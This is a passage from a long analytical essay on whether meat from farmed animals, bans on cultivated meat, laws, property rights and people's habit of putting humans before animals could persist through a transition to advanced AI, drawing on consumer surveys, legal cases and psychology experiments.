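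The essay gives an 80% chance that transformative AI leads to cultivated meat that can replace the range of animal products people eat now. If that happens, it gives a 40% chance that meat made without living animals becomes the majority of production, for a combined chance of 32%. It describes this forecast as mostly a feeling. Bentham's Bulldog, the pseudonymous blogger to whom the essay replies, also gives 80% for the technology but 70% for the second step, for a combined 56%. The two writers therefore disagree only about what people will choose to eat.

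Price could still matter to sellers after shoppers have stopped noticing it. A saving of 25 cents per person per year is worth $2 billion across eight billion people, and a company that passed it up would lose ground to competitors that took it. Caterers would probably buy whichever kind of meat cost less for nuggets, pies and school lunches, where few eaters ask about it. One reader of the essay adds that producers might also prefer growing meat in tanks for other reasons, such as avoiding disease outbreaks and slaughterhouses. But farms could win this competition if chicken raised in sheds were cheaper.

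### What people say they would eat

Most people are currently unwilling to eat cultivated meat. The Food Standards Agency's *A Rapid Evidence Review on Consumer Responses to Cell-Cultivated Products* found that between 16% and 41% of people in the United Kingdom were willing to eat it, depending on the survey. About 85% had concerns, most often about safety, unnaturalness and the effect on farmers. Willingness did not change significantly between 2022 and 2024, though it seems to have risen over a longer period. *Beyond Food Neophobia* reports that 15.6% of 2,520 urban adults aged 18 to 35 interviewed face to face in Türkiye were willing to eat it.

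In *Willingness to pay for sustainably innovated animal products and plant-based alternative foods*, Latka, Ahado and colleagues reviewed 67 studies and pooled most of them. On average, people wanted a 45% discount before they would choose a laboratory-made or genetically engineered product over the ordinary one, and a 43% discount for plant-based products. The 45% figure combines cultivated meat with gene-edited animal products, which people may dislike for different reasons, and the individual estimates varied enormously.

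Yu et al. (2025) combined 48 articles to see what predicts willingness to eat cultivated meat. Among personal traits, one of the best predictors was food technology neophobia, a fear of new ways of making food. But people's beliefs about the meat, such as whether it is ethical, disgusting or tasty, were stronger predictors than their traits. The Turkish survey found no independent link with neophobia, but it measured fear of unfamiliar food in general, and the people who have that fear may not be the same people who fear new food technology.

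If beliefs matter more than character, opinion could shift quite quickly. Faunalytics' *Education And Taste-Testing Show Promise For Promoting Cultivated Meat* describes an experiment in which participants who had read about the benefits of cultivated meat accepted it about as readily as conventional meat, with scores of 12.9 and 13.2. FoodIngredientsFirst's *Beyond "lab-grown"* also reports that American and German consumers were more likely to buy meat labelled "cultivated" than "lab-grown", but that the most sceptical tended to refuse it under any name.

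### What they do when they taste it

Survey answers are a poor guide to what people eat. Moulange and McAuliffe describe a study in which 59% of the meals people picked from a hypothetical menu contained no meat, compared with 36% of real sales. People evidently overstate how willing they are to give up meat, and they might also overstate how firmly they would refuse a product that few of them have ever seen.

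A 2020 experiment gives some reason to think the taste for meat could outlast cheap substitutes. Participants ate two burgers after hearing that one was made from cultivated meat. Both were ordinary beef, but people rated the supposedly cultivated one as tastier. It came in smaller pieces, which may have made it seem more special.

Similar tests with plant-based meat show labels moving people's ratings only a little, and in both directions. Rethink Priorities' *Price-, taste-, and convenience-competitive plant-based meat would not currently replace meat* (2023) goes through four of them:

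- Of 175 Americans who tasted four burgers, some knew what they were eating and others didn't. Knowing lowered the Beyond Burger from third place to fourth, while the Impossible Burger came first either way, ahead of pure beef.
- A smaller experiment with 86 Americans measured what they would pay. Labels seemed to raise the value of the Impossible Burger by 91 cents and lower that of the beef by 77 cents, but with so few people this could have been chance.
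- In France, 102 people compared a pork-style plant sausage with a real one on a scale from −10 (strongly prefer the animal sausage) to 10. Seeing the packaging moved the average from −6.2 to −4.3, so they still clearly preferred meat.
- A test with 53 people found no meaningful effect.

When two products are physically identical, only the label can put people off one of them, and these results suggest that the label matters little once people have the food in front of them. However, people who volunteer to taste novel burgers are probably less hostile to them than average, and trying one bite is different from buying the product every week. People's stated refusal to eat cultivated meat probably predicts fairly well who will buy it in its first years on sale, but not who would still refuse it after friends had served it to them a dozen times. It is an even poorer guide to what people will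 eat in canteens, where somebody else chooses the ingredients. Nobody can test this properly until ordinary shops sell cultivated meat.

### What they buy

Plant-based meat has been sold in ordinary shops for years, with discouraging results. Retail sales in the United States were $682 million in 2017 and $1.2 billion in 2023, according to the Good Food Institute (GFI), a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to meat. By 2025 they had dropped to $1 billion. AgFunderNews' *US alt-meat slump continues, but plant protein gains traction in beverages* reports that sales fell that year by 10% in value and 11% in number of packs.

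Other markets did better. Green Queen's *Global Sales of Plant-Based Food Grew by 3% in 2025* covers milk and other products as well as meat. Mishra (2026) reports that plant-based sales rose in Germany, Italy, France and Spain but fell in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. Dutch sales fell even though, according to Sentient Media, plant-based meat is already cheaper than animal meat there. But Mishra's figures also include milk, cheese and yogurt, so they do not show how sales of plant-based meat alone changed.

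The Rethink Priorities review looked for evidence that cheaper plant-based meat leads people to buy less animal meat. One study of American grocery sales estimated that a 10% cut in the price of plant-based meat would raise beef sales by 0.03%, while another estimated that it would lower them by 0.1%. Either change would have a negligible effect on cattle. Peacock, who wrote the review, has since published a revised version in the journal *Appetite* (2026), which still concludes that most meat-eating would continue even if plant-based meat matched animal meat on price, taste and convenience.

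This is good evidence against the idea that price and taste alone determine what people buy, but weaker evidence about cultivated meat. A pea-protein burger is a different food from beef, and a shopper can reject it without caring where beef comes from. Plant-based milk shows that a substitute can also win customers for its own sake. IFT puts its share of American milk sales at roughly 15 per cent, though it costs no less than dairy.

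### How long food habits last

In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (2012), the economists Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow compared the purchases of about 38,000 American households with where their members had lived, to find out how much of what people buy comes from their past and how much from their surroundings. When someone moves from a state where most people buy one brand of coffee to a state where most buy another, their purchases immediately shift about 60% of the way toward what is typical in the new state. Half of the remaining gap takes more than 20 years to close, and traces remain after 50.

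People keep such habits even when they are expensive. David Atkin's *The Caloric Costs of Culture* (2016) found that migrants between Indian states got fewer calories per rupee spent on food than their neighbours, because they kept buying the foods of their home state. The families whose favourite foods were worst suited to local prices would have consumed 7% more calories if they had adopted their neighbours' tastes. Many of these households were poor. If people will give up calories to eat familiar food, a rich society could keep a far more wasteful habit without noticing the expense.

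Fifty years is far short of lock-in. If the remaining 40% of the gap halved every 25 years, only 2.5% of the original difference would be left after a century. Even a person who lived for 500 years would lose nearly all of a childhood habit if the food around her changed.

That proviso matters because the American movers arrived in places where the shops and neighbours already favoured another brand. When a whole country eats slaughtered meat, people have no neighbours who favour a substitute, and their children learn the habit too. A food habit can therefore last as long as its supply does, and a new product has to win over people who grew up without it. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow think this helps explain why the first brands in a market can stay ahead for so long.

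### If people get rich first

Suppose AI makes poor countries rich ten years before anyone sells cultivated meat there. Families who used to eat chicken on Sundays now eat it every day. Their children grow up with favourite dishes made from slaughtered birds, and new farms open to supply them. By the time cultivated chicken goes on sale, people are used to slaughtered chicken and too rich for a lower price to tempt them to switch.

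This could add decades of farming at a much larger scale than today's, which would be a catastrophe for the animals in the sheds. It seems unlikely to become permanent unless something else sustained it, because the habit would still fade as the new product spread. Moulange and McAuliffe also point out that higher incomes could raise or lower demand for farmed meat, since wealthy people might be more willing to try premium cultivated meat.

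### Oxen and riding horses

Many people who expect AGI to transform the world think technology will replace farmed animals, as it replaced draught oxen. Advocates of meat substitutes often compare farmed animals to carriage horses and to whales hunted for lamp oil. The essay on factory farms quotes Matt Reardon, who argues that keeping factory farms in a world of vastly better options would take "a pathological obsession with maintaining traditions". The essay responds that people have many such obsessions, and that what Reardon calls efficient would seem weird to most people.

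The comparison with oxen is incomplete because with meat the animal is the product, and many buyers care where it came from. Nobody who buys bread can taste whether an ox or a tractor ploughed the field, and hardly anyone cares. Tractors and cars replaced working horses, yet people still keep horses because they enjoy riding them. Cattle could survive in the same way, for people who like the idea of a farm.

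In the discussion under the essay, its author imagines a customer who is attached to the idea of happy animals that live in a pasture and have "one bad day". Chemical analysis showing that cultivated meat is the same would not persuade him, and in a very rich world AI might provide the pasture. The pooled studies suggest a market for this. Latka and colleagues found that people would pay 78% more for animal products with improved welfare, the largest premium for any product group they examined. Status could add to the demand if everyone can afford a perfect cultivated steak, because a steak from a particular cow would then be something to show off.

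Farming for nostalgia would probably involve far fewer animals than farming does today, because customers who want meat from a pasture would not buy it from a shed of 30,000 chickens. The animals might also live much better. The essay argues that farms treat animals badly because good treatment costs money, and that this cost will shrink relative to people's wealth, but it concedes that farms already neglect improvements that would cost almost nothing. Even a permanent taste for meat from animals could therefore mean either a few million well-kept cattle or a great many badly kept chickens.

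Several readers of the essay had a more basic doubt about whether the future will contain many people who eat. They expect most minds to be digital, with biological humans surviving as a small community, much as the Amish do today. Meat would then be a minor matter for civilisation as a whole, though it would still matter on Earth if digital minds left the planet to biological humans.

The riding horse seems the better comparison of the two animals. Once cultivated meat is as good and as cheap as ordinary meat, meat from animals will probably disappear from pies and nuggets well before it disappears from Christmas dinner. Eating animals could then last for centuries as a hobby.

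### What could make the taste permanent

A taste cannot lock itself in, because each generation has to acquire it again and may not. Even if parents could choose their children's preferences, most would presumably choose a normal appetite, which cultured beef would satisfy, and few would ask for a preference for meat from slaughtered animals.

A meat company could prolong the taste for meat from animals by advertising it, or by buying patents on cultivated meat and leaving them unused. It would do this only while animals were more profitable. If cultivated meat became cheaper to produce, the company would sell that instead and use its advertising budget to persuade customers that it was the same as the meat they were used to.

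AI systems might preserve the habit with less effort. A household assistant might order groceries based on what the family ate last month. It never suggests cultivated chicken because nobody has asked for it, and the family never asks because the chicken it already buys is always good and costs almost nothing. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero modelled this delay, and diet is an easy case of it. The low price strengthens the default because nobody complains about the bill. Still, one curious family member could end it by asking for something else.

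A law that banned cultivated meat would leave the teenager with no other meat to ask for. It would also keep the taste for slaughtered meat from fading as migrants' tastes do, since the rival product would never reach the shops. Voters who have only ever eaten slaughtered meat have little reason to demand a repeal, so the law and the habit could sustain each other long after the ranchers had gone.

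## Could today's laws, constitutions and property rights survive the transition?

Ordinary laws often outlast the people who wrote them, even without AI to enforce them, but most constitutions do not. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton recorded when countries adopted, replaced or suspended nearly every national constitution written since 1789, and used survival analysis to estimate the chance that a constitution ends at each age. About half ended before they were twenty years old, and only about a fifth reached fifty. Constitutions lasted longer if they were easy to amend, went into detail, and had many groups involved in writing them. Trying to make a constitution last by forbidding changes to it may therefore backfire.

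In *Persistence in Policy* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 policies that voters in American states had narrowly accepted or rejected since 1900. A policy that won 50.5% of the vote was about as popular as one that won 49.5%, so any later difference between them is probably due to the result of the vote. Winning raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. If laws simply followed public opinion, the gap would have closed as voters repealed many of the narrow winners and adopted many of the narrow losers. Freitas-Groff argues that it lasts because people stop paying attention to an issue after the vote.

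New rulers usually want a new constitution but seldom have a reason to rewrite the rules on fishing licences. France's civil code of 1804 has outlasted two emperors, three kings and three republics, though legislators have rewritten much of it. Dull laws may therefore be more likely to survive the transition than famous ones. But the arrival of AGI would test laws much more severely than a century of ordinary American politics.

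### The bans on cultivated meat

Eight American states have banned the sale of cultivated meat. Florida and Alabama acted in 2024, and Mississippi, Montana, Indiana, Nebraska and Texas in 2025. South Dakota followed in March 2026, according to Green Queen's *South Dakota Becomes Eighth US State to Ban Cultivated Meat* (2026). Italy passed the first ban in the European Union in 2023, according to Telex's *Hungarian Parliament votes to ban artificial meat* (2025), and Hungary's parliament voted for one in November 2025.

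Politicians have been open about whom the bans protect. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said his state's law would protect farmers, according to DTN's *Florida Lab Meat Ban Survives Appeal* (2026). In Texas, a leading sponsor told the House that "the goal of this bill is to protect our agriculture industry", according to the Institute for Justice, which represents two companies suing the state. The text that Hungary sent to the European Commission gives a broader reason, describing unconventional ways of producing food as a threat to fundamental values. A ban based on national values can outlast one that protects ranchers, because it can keep its supporters after the ranchers have retired and the last farm has closed.

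None of these votes was close. Green Queen's *Texas, America's Largest Beef Producer, Becomes Seventh State to Ban Cultivated Meat* reports that the Texas Senate passed its ban without opposition. Hungary's parliament voted 140 to 10, with 18 abstentions. Each one therefore mattered less than the close votes Freitas-Groff studied. If the Texas bill had failed, much the same majority could have passed it in the next session.

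Some ranchers prefer a temporary ban on lab-grown meat to a permanent one. In South Dakota, Representative Julie Auch proposed a permanent ban because she feared that environmentalists were trying to destroy the livestock industry, according to Aberdeen Insider's *Lab-grown meat could still be a long way from widespread availability*. Governor Larry Rhoden, himself a rancher, vetoed it and signed a five-year ban instead. The state's cattlemen's association preferred the shorter ban, partly because it feared that a permanent one would lead to retaliation against ordinary beef in other markets. Arizona's legislators considered a ban with prison terms of up to 18 months, but in June 2026 the state instead enacted a law requiring labels on lab-grown meat (Giddens 2026, *Hobbs signs 'Groseta Act'*).

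Three of the eight state bans have an end date. Indiana's ends in June 2027. The Texas ban ends in September 2027 unless legislators extend it, and sellers will then have to label the meat, according to Texas Scorecard's *Federal Judge Lets Lawsuit Over Texas Lab-Grown Meat Ban Proceed*. South Dakota's ends on 30 June 2031 under the South Dakota Legislature's *Senate Bill 124* (2026). If people mostly forget about a law once it has passed, the end date may be its most important provision, because a ban without one stays in force until someone acts to remove it.

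Courts could end some of the bans sooner. Upside Foods, a Californian company that grows chicken from cells, sued Florida, arguing that federal law on poultry inspection overrides the state's ban. In March 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the ban while the case continued. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Eleventh Circuit Takes Up Florida's Ban on Cell-Cultured Meat* explains that federal law stops states from adding their own rules about a plant's ingredients, premises or operations. The judges held that chicken cells are not an "ingredient" of chicken, and that a ban on a whole product does not regulate how the company runs its plant. Upside's other claim, that Florida is unconstitutionally discriminating against companies from other states, is still before the lower court.

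One of the appeal judges compared Florida's ban to state bans on foie gras and horsemeat, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida's Lab-Grown Meat Ban Survives Upside Foods' Appeal* (2026). Animal advocates campaigned for many such bans. If states can ban foie gras to protect ducks, they may also be able to ban cultivated chicken to protect farmers. A constitution that permanently preserved this power would not settle which kinds of meat stay legal.

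### Could the whole European Union ban it?

The example of neighbouring countries would be less likely to undermine an EU-wide ban on cultivated meat than a national one, because fewer neighbours would sell it. The European Commission would ordinarily have to propose the ban. The European Parliament would then have to approve it, as would at least 15 of the 27 national governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four governments can block a law if they represent more than 35% of the population.

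Italy and Hungary have voted to ban cultivated meat, Romania's senate has approved a ban, and France and Austria have called for tighter rules. These five countries have about 37% of the EU's population, so together they could block a law that forced every member state to allow cultivated meat, but they could not impose a ban on the other 22.

A larger group is closer to the threshold. In January 2024 Austria, France and Italy asked their fellow EU farm ministers for a radical overhaul of the rules on cultivated meat, and Green Queen's *Here's What Went Down at the EU Agrifish Council Meeting* lists ten more countries that supported them. The thirteen have about 62% of the EU's population. If all of them voted for a ban, they would need only two more countries, with about another 3% of the population between them. But they had asked for tougher rules, which many governments would support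 without wanting a ban. When Hungary announced a plan to ban cultivated meat, the Commission called it "unjustified" and several member states agreed, according to ProVeg International's *ProVeg welcomes EU assessment of Hungary's proposed cultivated meat ban*.

The EU has so far agreed on a milder measure, a regulation published in July 2026 that reserves certain meat names for products from animals (NOVA Consumer Lab, *The Naming of Meat Alternatives under EU Food Law*). Substitutes can still be called "burgers" but not "beef". National bans might also be overturned if the EU approved a cultivated product, because the producer could then sue Italy or Hungary for keeping an approved food out of the single market.

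### Waiting for approval

The EU can keep cultivated meat out of shops without banning it, because a new kind of food can't legally be sold there until the EU adds it to a list of approved foods. Food Safety News' *EFSA's novel food review has the cell cultured industry waiting* (2025) reports that the first application for cultivated meat, a foie gras from the French company Gourmey, was still under review in August 2025. Approval takes at least 18 months, according to GFI Europe's *Misinformation about cultivated meat brought to EU Council meeting*.

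AI could shorten only part of that wait. Under EU rules, the food safety authority normally has nine months to give its scientific opinion. The Commission then has up to seven months to draft an approval, which national representatives vote on. Even if AI finished the scientific work in an afternoon, the Commission could still take seven months to draft the approval.

The animal welfare researcher Hannah McKay has examined what AGI would have to change before cultivated meat could succeed. She thinks AI could help companies assemble evidence of safety, and notes that American and British food regulators have begun to use AI tools. But she thinks a human official may still make the final decision, because somebody has to be legally accountable and an agency that approved a harmful food on an AI's advice would suffer for it. AI could even lengthen the queue for approval by helping companies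 submit far more applications. At a conference in 2026, most members of an industry panel chose quick approval over a 100,000-litre bioreactor or a much cheaper growth medium.

A two-year delay could lead to lock-in if someone froze the rules in the meantime. An AI system instructed to enforce food law exactly as it stood would keep cultivated meat off the market for ever because nobody had added it to the list in time, even if no legislator had voted against it.

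### Multiplying the obstacles

McKay offers a calculation to show how several likely steps can lead to an unlikely result. She supposes that there is a 95% chance that AGI solves the remaining science, an 85% chance that companies can then manufacture the meat cheaply, and a 50% chance that regulators speed up. She adds a 40% chance that political opposition eases and a 70% chance that consumers accept the product. The chance that all five happen is then

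0.95 × 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 ≈ 0.11.

These are examples, and McKay does not present 11% as her forecast.

The multiplication assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at the others. Without that assumption, the same five numbers could give any combined probability from zero to 40%. It cannot exceed 40% because all five steps cannot succeed together more often than the least likely one succeeds.

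Politicians who stop opposing cultivated meat might also tell regulators to hurry. If regulators sped up every time opposition eased, the 50% chance assigned to faster regulation would no longer lower the total, which would double to about 23%. But cheaper production might alarm ranchers who had ignored cultivated meat while it was expensive. If opposition eased in only 30% of the cases in which manufacturing succeeded, the total would fall to about 8%. McKay mentions that such links could raise or lower the total, and doubts that allowing for them would make it high.

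One of her readers objected that all of this can happen more than once. A state can ban cultivated meat, repeal the ban and pass it again, so it may be more useful to ask what the long-run pattern will be. In a hypothetical case where a state with a ban has a 5% chance of repealing it each year, and a state without one has a 1% chance of passing it, the ban will be in force about one-sixth of the time in the long run, whether or not the state started with one.

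Permanently fixing the law along the way makes a great difference. With the same numbers, a state with a ban today has a 78% chance of having one in five years, but only a 20% chance in fifty. If the transition came early, a ban that would otherwise almost certainly have been repealed could become permanent.

The same reader expects European governments to make cultivated meat harder to sell without banning it, and eventually to find it easier to pay farmers than to ban their competitors. The reader also expects animal farming to shrink gradually as people stop wanting to work in it, which assumes that farms will still need workers.

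### Buying meat that nobody eats

Government payments could keep farms running even without customers. In the United States, the Department of Agriculture buys surplus farm products, many of which go to schools and food banks. In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West (2025) suggest that a law like this, perhaps enforced by AI, could perpetuate factory farming after people had stopped eating meat. This could happen without anyone intending it, and it would benefit nobody. Robots could raise the chickens, an AI purchasing officer could pay for them, and machines could store the meat and later burn it.

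Vaintrob and West wrote their review in about two days and present its conclusions as best guesses. They think some parts of American law are unusually likely to survive the transition. They also worry about well-meant agreements that promise to let historical practices continue, though they expect many of them to lapse fairly soon.

From 1949, American law supported the price of milk by having the government buy the butter, cheese and powdered milk that dairies could not sell at a set price. When President Reagan announced a cheese giveaway in December 1981, he said the government owned more than 560 million pounds of it. The programme was costing about $2 billion a year, and the expense eventually forced Congress to lower the support price and pay some farmers to give up dairying. A society made many times richer by AI might not notice an expense of that size, and so might leave such a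 law in place.

The present purchases would not sustain an industry without customers. Much of the money comes from a fixed share of customs revenue, officials have discretion over what to buy, and the government spends far less on meat than the public does. The law would first have to require officials to buy whatever farms produced, as the dairy law did. However, this funding could grow without a vote if AI greatly increased imports and the tariffs stayed in place.

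Ridicule could also end this kind of accidental lock-in. If a government burned millions of chickens a year, its opponents could easily mock it, and a single vote could stop the practice. The lock-in is most likely if the payments are a tiny part of a vast budget that only AI systems read.

### Would a company keep its promise about hens?

Companies can abandon promises more easily than governments can repeal laws. Animal advocates have persuaded many food companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Vaintrob and West doubt that McDonald's would honour such a pledge in an economy where human labour had no value. McDonald's might not exist by then, and egg farming might not either. They therefore advise advocates to count only the suffering that a pledge prevents before the transition, unless there is a specific reason to expect the pledge to last longer.

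Allowing for AI makes a large difference to how much a campaign seems to achieve. An analysis of Anima International's work in Poland used a curve on which the median commitment stays relevant for 37 years. Vaintrob and West drew another curve that allows for AI and has a median of only 9 years, though they call it oversimplified and do not strongly endorse it. If the risk were the same every year, about 2% of the remaining commitments would become irrelevant annually with the 37-year median, and about 7% with the 9-year median. A campaign that helped the same number of hens each year would then achieve about a quarter as much in total with the shorter median.

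Such pledges may last a little longer. McDonald's has said that its American restaurants already use only cage-free eggs, so the barns and purchasing specifications are already in place. An AI purchasing system might copy "cage-free" from one contract to the next even if no one remembered the campaign. But if robots could rebuild every barn in a month, the company would lose little by dropping the pledge. A pledge could survive the transition out of habit, but nothing would make it permanent.

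### Would ordinary politics survive?

Michael Dickens, who writes about AI and animal welfare, thinks analyses of AGI should not assume that lobbyists, regulators and legislatures would carry on as they do now. He expects nearly everyone would be unemployed if AI could cheaply do the work of a highly skilled person, in as many copies as anyone wanted. He finds it hard to believe that ranchers would still lobby the same officials then. If AI systems replaced the regulators, we could no longer use the habits of human regulators to predict how long approval takes.

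Dickens adds that assuming politics will stay the same, because its future is hard to predict, is still a prediction, and he thinks it is a poor one. He would rather assume that the first AGI becomes a world government that follows a written constitution. He considers this unlikely too, but more likely than a world in which only technology changes. It would also be simpler to analyse, since only the text of that constitution would matter.

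McKay replied that institutions and tastes may be quite slow to change, at least for a while. Societies might insist on human decision-makers for longer than people expect, because old rules remain in force or because people prefer a slower process that they trust. She accepts that most of her conclusions would not hold if superintelligence arrived soon after AGI.

Dickens is probably right that nobody can use today's lobbying to predict politics after AGI. But today's laws could still survive, because laws can outlive the politics that produced them, as the French civil code did. The Bolsheviks discarded Russia's old laws within about a year of taking power, but they had an ideology that condemned those laws. An AI administration that only needed a set of rules to start with might adopt the existing ones, including any about meat.

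If ordinary politics ended, ordinary campaigns to repeal laws would end too. Companies such as Upside can challenge Florida's ban on cultivated meat because they have investors, lawyers and access to independent courts. If they lost all three while inspectors kept enforcing the ban, it would be harder to overturn than it is now.

### A constitution with AI to enforce it

People might also deliberately preserve rules through the transition by having AI enforce a constitution. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill compares consulting a stored copy of the original AI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle disputes instead of asking the Supreme Court.

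He thinks the American founders may already have secured lasting influence without any such technology. They wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have survived for over 250 years in modified but recognisable form and become more powerful. If the United States won the race to superintelligence and then built AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders would have steered the long-term future in a direction they preferred.

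If the US Constitution survived the transition, it is unclear how much credit the founders would deserve, since liberal ideas were spreading in Britain and France as well and might have prevailed without them. The Constitution has also lasted partly because Americans kept changing it. The original text protected slavery, and they have amended it 27 times. Much would depend on whether the AI enforced the document as the founders understood it or as courts read it on the day of the handover. Enforcing the founders' understanding might overturn two centuries of later judgments.

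The Constitution determines who makes the laws about farm animals, though it does not mention them. South Dakota, with fewer than a million people, has as many senators as California, with about 39 million. Article V forbids any amendment that deprives a state of its equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. An AI that enforced the Constitution would preserve the ranching states' influence, perhaps long after ranching there had ended. It would also enforce the limits on discrimination against other states' businesses, on which Upside relies, and those limits could invalidate the ban that the ranchers' representatives had passed.

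### Who owns what when growth takes off

Property may have a better chance of surviving than most laws, because the people who own the most have strong reasons to defend it. Without AI, inherited advantages fade, though slowly. In *Intergenerational Mobility in the Very Long Run* (2016), Guglielmo Barone and Sauro Mocetti matched surnames in Florence's 1427 tax records with those of taxpayers in 2011. Most of the original gap had closed after almost six centuries, but people who shared a surname with a family near the top of the earnings scale in 1427 still earned about 5% more than those who shared one with a family near the bottom. The difference in wealth was more than 10%.

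AGI could stop such gaps from closing in the usual ways. If owners stopped dying, their heirs would have no estates to divide. People without property have been able to catch up by working and saving, but they could not if AI did every job for less than a person needs to live on. If the value of capital doubled every year for ten years, someone who began with $1 million in shares would have about $1 billion, while someone who began with nothing and lost her job would still have nothing unless the government or the owners chose to share wealth with her.

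The gap could become far larger in space if star systems prove as easy to defend as MacAskill thinks they might. Much would then depend on how people first shared them out. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour whichever groups were most powerful when settlement began, while an auction would favour the richest. A government could instead allocate them on some principle, but it might choose a bad one. Later sales and gifts would change who owned what, but the original owners would decide whether to make them. Settlement could begin soon after AI starts to improve very quickly. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies too.

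These holdings all depend on enforcement. A title deed is worth little if whoever controls the AI police does not recognise it, so a violent transition could wipe out present fortunes as thoroughly as the Russian Revolution did. A peaceful transition is more likely to preserve them, because rich and powerful people will be more willing to accept a new order if they can keep what they have.

In most legal systems, animals are property too. A peace settlement that guaranteed everyone's existing property would guarantee a rancher's right to his herd, even if the negotiators never considered animals.

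## Would people go on putting humans before other animals?

A rancher can own a herd because nearly everyone thinks that humans matter more than cattle. This attitude, human priority, supports much more than eating meat. People who had given up animal products might still test drugs on monkeys, poison rats in their cellars and drain marshes to build houses. Human priority could therefore outlast animal farming and still affect every decision in which people's interests conflicted with those of animals.

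### What people choose when they can save only one

Critics of human priority call it speciesism, meaning that it gives a being's interests less weight because of its species. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, measured this attitude by asking people to rate six statements, such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average among 1,108 Americans was 3.64, slightly on the side of disagreement. When 333 people answered twice, four weeks apart, their two scores had a correlation of 0.88, where the maximum is 1. The attitude is evidently more than a passing mood, but four weeks is too short to tell whether it would last a century.

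In another sample of 242 people, those who scored higher on speciesism also tended to score higher on sexism (a correlation of 0.41) and racism (0.32). Much of this overlap seems to come from a general liking for hierarchy. After adjusting for how far each person approved of some groups dominating others, the correlation with racism fell to 0.01 and the one with sexism to 0.20. Caviola and colleagues conclude that speciesism is psychologically the same kind of prejudice as racism and sexism. But even with correlations of this size, many people could believe in human equality and still put humans before other animals.

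People who only weakly support putting humans first in a questionnaire may do so firmly when they have to choose. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) asked 250 Americans to imagine a human and a chimpanzee with the same fatal disease and only one dose of medicine. When participants were told that both had the same mental capacities, at the higher of two levels, and could suffer equally, 78% chose to save the human and 3% the chimpanzee. When the chimpanzee was described as having the more capable mind, 66% still chose the human.

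Further experiments used less realistic cases. One, with 253 people, included chimpanzees that were as intelligent as a typical human or more intelligent. Another split 559 people into three groups, who chose between humans and either monkeys or one of two imaginary alien species. The table gives averages over several pairings. The effect size *d* is the distance between the average answer and a neutral one, in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large.

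| Alternative to saving a human | Saved the human | Neutral | Saved the other | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee with an equally capable mind | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% | 1.07 |
| Chimpanzee with a more capable mind | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% | 0.42 |
| Monkey | 85.3% | 8.4% | 6.3% | 1.51 |
| Alien from a species with animal-like minds | 60.2% | 32.0% | 7.7% | 0.80 |
| Alien from a species with human-like minds | 55.1% | 36.4% | 8.6% | 0.65 |

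Intelligence matters to people, since far more of them saved the chimpanzee when it was cleverer than the human. But most still chose the human when the two were equally intelligent, so a difference in intelligence can't be the only reason people favour humans. Caviola and colleagues conclude that the main reason is species membership itself.

The results for aliens complicate that conclusion. People favoured humans less strongly over aliens than over monkeys, even when the typical alien had a mind like a monkey's, so belonging to another species can't be all that counted against the monkeys. Part of what looks like loyalty to humans may be a low opinion of animals in particular. A new kind of mind might therefore start with a better standing than pigs have now, although people may think of an AI system as a machine and of an alien as a living creature.

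Putting humans first also involves being more willing to sacrifice some animals to save others than to do the same with people. Caviola (2020) quotes the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who thought it would be permissible to kill one chicken to save five. Hardly anyone says this about people. Governments kill millions of healthy hens to stop outbreaks of bird flu, but nobody would propose killing healthy villagers to stop an epidemic. An AI system that inherited this whole attitude would give animals less weight than people and would also be willing to sacrifice them for each other.

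People rank animals differently. Jaeger and Wilks (2023), in *The relative importance of target and judge characteristics*, asked 836 people in the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia which beings deserved moral concern. Some of the variation in their answers came from the being and some from the person judging it. A part as large as either of these came from the combination of the two, as when one person cares about pigs but not fish and another about whales but not pigs. The Vegan Society's *Circles of Compassion* summarises the typical order as family and friends, other people, highly sentient animals, the environment, less sentient animals and then plants. Anyone who wanted to make present attitudes to animals permanent would have to choose among people's differing rankings.

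### Children and sinking boats

Young children put humans first much less often than adults do. Wilks and Caviola (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, told 207 American children aged 5 to 9 and 222 adults that two boats were sinking and that they could save only one boat. With one person on the first boat and one dog on the second, 35% of the children saved the person, 28% saved the dog and the rest could not decide. Among adults, 85% saved the person. With a hundred dogs on the second boat, 71% of the children saved the dogs, while 61% of the adults saved the person. (The abstract's "almost all" adults overstates the result for dogs.) Children valued pigs less than dogs, but most chose ten pigs over one person.

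The difference between children and adults accounted for about 36% of the variation in people's overall scores, a very large effect. Children and adults gave similar ratings of how intelligent dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel, so different beliefs about animals don't explain the gap. Children's liking for dogs doesn't explain it on its own either, because the gap was much the same in a second experiment, in which 61 children and 64 adults said what a man who always does the right thing would do.

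A newer study, *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), tests whether children care less than adults about species or about intelligence. Children aged 6 to 10 and adults heard about a magical snowfall that had made some people and some monkeys very clever and others much less so. When a person and a monkey were equally clever, children were less inclined than adults to save the person, both in the United States (*d* = 0.74, 58 children and 64 adults) and in Spain (*d* = 0.55, 94 children and 91 adults). Children therefore seem to give species itself less weight than adults do.

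In Spain the participants also chose between one person and five monkeys, and children and adults did not differ significantly. The adults were about evenly split when the person and the monkeys were equally clever. They favored humans much less than the American adults did when they chose to let a hundred dogs drown, though the animals and the stories were different. How many animals people think a human life is worth may depend a good deal on how they are asked.

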